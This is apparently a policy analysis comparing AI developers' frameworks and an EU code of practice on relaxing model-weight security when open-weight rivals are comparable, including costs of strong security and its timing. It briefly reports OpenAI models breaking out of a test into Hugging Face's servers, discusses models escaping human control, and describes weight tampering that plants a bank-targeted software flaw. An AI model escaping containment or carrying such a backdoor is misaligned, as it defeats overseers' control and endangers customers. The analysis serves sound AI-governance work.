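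| Microsoft | February 2025 | Existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models" | How dangerous the model counts as |
| Amazon | February 2025 | "other publicly available research or existing tools" | Whether the model crosses a threshold |

Google's clause addresses weights most directly. Google reasons that "the marginal benefit of higher security is limited" if a model is not meaningfully more capable than less protected public models.

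Three of these companies have since replaced their policies, so the wording in the table may no longer apply to them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Meta adopted its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April, and *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as more rigorous. Google published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) the same month. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, Google still holds that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI's clause seems to be still in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September it used the framework to classify Astra.

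OpenAI and Google first decide that a model is dangerous and then consider whether rivals' models justify weaker protection. As their policies are worded, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous at all. A model with a free equivalent might never cross their threshold, and the company would then have no special protection to lower and no reduction to announce. Amazon's clause is the vaguest, since its only example of an existing tool is internet search.

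### The EU's exemption

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply. Commitment 6 of the code covers unauthorised access to models, including theft. It exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. For any other model, the company must maintain the protection until it publishes the parameters or securely deletes them.

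Williams and colleagues take this to mean that a company may judge security risks by comparison with open models. They find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety risks, such as misuse by a model's ordinary customers. Their reading deserves some weight because one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code.

This rule is a cautious version of the argument against costly security. It lets a developer relax security for a closed model only once an open-weight model is stronger, not when the closed model is just a few months ahead. If open-weight models take about six months to catch up, a developer has to protect each new model for about six months, so a company that releases a better model every few months would always have at least one to protect.

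Deciding what counts as inferior is difficult. By Amazon's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.2 on one programming test but scored half as high on a set of science tasks. A closed model could be worse than Kimi on average and still be better at biology. An exemption based on average scores would then remove protection from the ability that most needs it. Comparing dangerous abilities one at a time would avoid this, but it requires tests that hardly exist for biology.

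### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk from doing so "would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The original 2023 policy had allowed such a reduction only in an "extreme emergency".

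In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It has revised the policy four times since. The table compares these plans and recommendations on security, as they appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

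| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections, called ASL-3, or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4 |

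ASL-3 is a package of filters, access controls and security measures that Anthropic introduced in May 2025. The security measures are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic excluded both groups because it thought the main biological danger would come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

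RAND's SL4, the security level meant to stop routine operations by a leading state's spies, now appears only among the recommendations in Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong protection that it could lower if rivals did less, but it now starts from weaker protection and will raise it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

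An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. Two of its three commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could either replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If only Anthropic has such a model or soon will, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, again delaying if necessary. The third commitment applies to any model. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

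Unlike the old footnote, which could only lower protection, these commitments can only raise it. But neither of the first two would apply if a less careful competitor were close behind, and that competitor could be a developer of open-weight models. Once such a developer publishes a highly capable model, anyone can remove the safeguards, so the developer could hardly make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. One such release could prevent the second commitment from ever taking effect.

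Anthropic has also made it harder to justify its decisions by pointing to rivals. If it considers the industry's overall risk high, and goes ahead partly because rivals' models pose similar risks, it must publish the comparison, explain how it affected the decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

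Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to see it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open. But they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have forced a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always allowed for changes if rivals did less. He concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was binding.

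### GovAI's objections

The companies argue that strong protection does little good once a similar model is available with weak protection. Williams and colleagues suspect that the companies also fear falling behind competitors that don't spend money and time on protection, a motive that appears in none of the frameworks. They think it is often sensible to measure the risk a model adds, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

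Their first objection is that companies know too little about each other. A company would have to establish that a rival's model was both dangerous and poorly protected. But when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not yet tell whether its own model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3. A rival may also exaggerate its model's abilities or keep some safeguards secret. And a company that wants to save money is likely to interpret unclear evidence in its own favour.

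The second is that risks can add up. More people will get bad medical advice if two popular chatbots are careless than if only one is. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Criminals may not know which model is most dangerous, may find it hard to switch to that model, or may combine two models with different strengths.

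Standards can also weaken even if every company judges correctly. One careless developer could lower the standard for everyone else, or many companies could each add a small risk, as can happen with a series of open releases. Companies could also face legal liability. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to make him ill. Each mine could argue that the others would have made him ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable. A developer that relaxed its security after acknowledging a risk could face a similar claim.

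Most of these objections apply more strongly to weakening a chatbot's filters than to relaxing security for a model's weights once an open-weight model has surpassed it. Anyone can find out what Kimi can do by downloading it, training away its refusals and testing it. Safeguards outside the model don't need assessing, since whoever runs it can leave them off. A stolen copy of a closed model would reach far fewer people than a popular chatbot does. Switching to Kimi is no obstacle, because renting it from a hosting company is easier than running a stolen model. Kimi would still be free to download even if other developers guarded their weaker models more closely.

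A thief might still combine models, using Kimi for most of an attack and a stolen model for the one step it does better. This is another reason to compare abilities one at a time. But the EU's code seems right to treat weight security differently from other safeguards.

### A closed model slightly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro

A hypothetical company sells a closed model that scores 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, two points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, and is slightly worse than Kimi at hacking and biology. The rules would differ greatly in how they treat this model.

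The EU code would not require the company to apply Commitment 6 to this model. Google's 2025 wording would let the company choose a lower security level. OpenAI's clause would apply only if Kimi had High or Critical capability, and the company would have to announce the change. The clause also requires the company to stay more protective than the rival, but that would mean little here, since any security on the weights is more protective than publishing them. Under Microsoft's approach, the company might conclude that the model adds too little danger to need special protection.

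Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, but its policy would be the strictest in this case. If the model could help people with basic training make known weapons, the company would have to keep ASL-3 protections no matter how capable Kimi was.

Guarding a closed model's weights would do little for public safety when a thief could download a better model for free. Exceptions include a version trained on classified documents, as Brundage pointed out, and a model with a dangerous skill that nobody has tested for.

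The company would still have other things to protect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how OpenAI meets Californian and European law, lists customer data and training data as critical assets alongside model weights. Customers send chatbots medical records, contracts and unreleased software, and Kimi's existence does not make any of that less private. The company's unpublished research methods could help a rival build better models for years. If the company is working on a stronger model, an intruder looking for the old weights may find the new ones too.

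Tampering is a separate danger, because the attacker wants to change the weights, not copy them. An attacker might train the model to write a subtle flaw into software whenever it works for a particular bank. Customers would be in just as much danger even if a better model were freely available elsewhere. Anthropic includes modified weights among the threats its industry recommendations are meant to address.

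A developer can guard against some tampering at little expense. It calculates a short fingerprint of the approved weight file, called a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters even one number. It stores the fingerprint separately, requires two people to approve any new one, and checks the file against it before loading. These steps do not stop a thief from copying the weights or detect corruption introduced during training, before the developer approves the file.

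Some security measures also protect the outside world from the model. OpenAI put more barriers between its research machines and the internet after its models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers. Such barriers make it harder both for a model to escape and for a thief to get data out.

So the company could safely drop only the measures that mainly stop people from copying the model weights, such as strict limits on outgoing data. It would save little if it also had a stronger model that needed those measures. The saving would be largest for a company whose best model is less capable than Kimi, as Meta's Muse Wonder was in November. Even that company would need secure logins, careful logging and staff screening.

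### What strong security costs

Companies have published little about the cost of SL4 or SL5. The most detailed recent account of how tighter security burdens a frontier developer is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The company wrote that meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant share of its work with Astra. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

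OpenAI took these measures mainly to contain its own models, so they are only a rough guide to what stopping thieves would require. OpenAI's isolated networks, fewer standing permissions and better logs would also hinder a spy, but SL5 would require much more. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky says that nobody can currently achieve SL5. He also stresses how much work even ASL-3 took.

Slower research may matter more to a company than the direct expense of security. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its closest rival and the two improve at the same speed. If security slows the developer's research by 10%, it loses 1.2 months of progress a year, and its lead disappears in two and a half years. If security halves its research speed, the lead disappears in six months. A single two-week pause uses up about 15% of the lead but has no further effect. Companies can therefore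 tolerate a one-off interruption to install better security much more easily than rules that slow every experiment afterwards.

These figures also explain why Anthropic calls SL4 a matter for the whole industry. If all the leading companies accepted the same 10% slowdown, none would lose ground to the others. They would still lose some of their lead over open-weight developers that did not slow down, which would shorten the time their weights were worth stealing.

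### Building security before it is needed

RAND thought some of the measures needed for SL5 might take five years. If a company began work on SL5 on the day it finished a model that needed it, and the work took that long, open-weight developers with a six-month lag would match the model four and a half years before the security was ready. Even with a one-year lag, they would match it four years before. The short lag strengthens Brundage's argument for working on strong protection before anyone knows which weights will need it.

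OpenAI's experience shows that security preparation can fall behind model development. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capability and expected to update its framework before it did. The framework listed required security practices for High models but none specifically for Critical ones. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it was still promising to revise the framework, while much of its work on Astra waited for more secure machines. Part of the delay to its research occurred because OpenAI raised its standards after the model existed.

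Long building times also limit what clauses about rivals' models can sensibly do. A company can't dismantle a secure data centre when Moonshot publishes a better model in November and rebuild it for its own next model in February, but it can move individual models. Once an open-weight model has surpassed an old closed one in every dangerous skill, the company could move the old model out of the secure data centre, which would make it easier to study and cheaper to run. The company would still build and maintain the data centre, and would use the clause to decide which models get the strongest protection.

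A company has some reason to wait, because security it designs now may not suit the chips or attacks of 2030. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, which could make strong protection cheaper and quicker to build. Open-weight models might also catch up completely, leaving an expensive facility with little to protect. But attackers will have better models too, and AI can only speed up construction and staff vetting so much. The company risks wasting money if it builds too early and permanently losing control of its weights if it builds too late.

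One compromise is to fund security research now and delay the most disruptive measures. Anthropic's published safety goals include "moonshot" projects to find new ways of resisting the best-resourced attackers. Such research costs much less than running every current model at SL5, and it could shorten the five years. But Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and a company in a close race will find them easiest to postpone while none of its current models seems to need the added protection.
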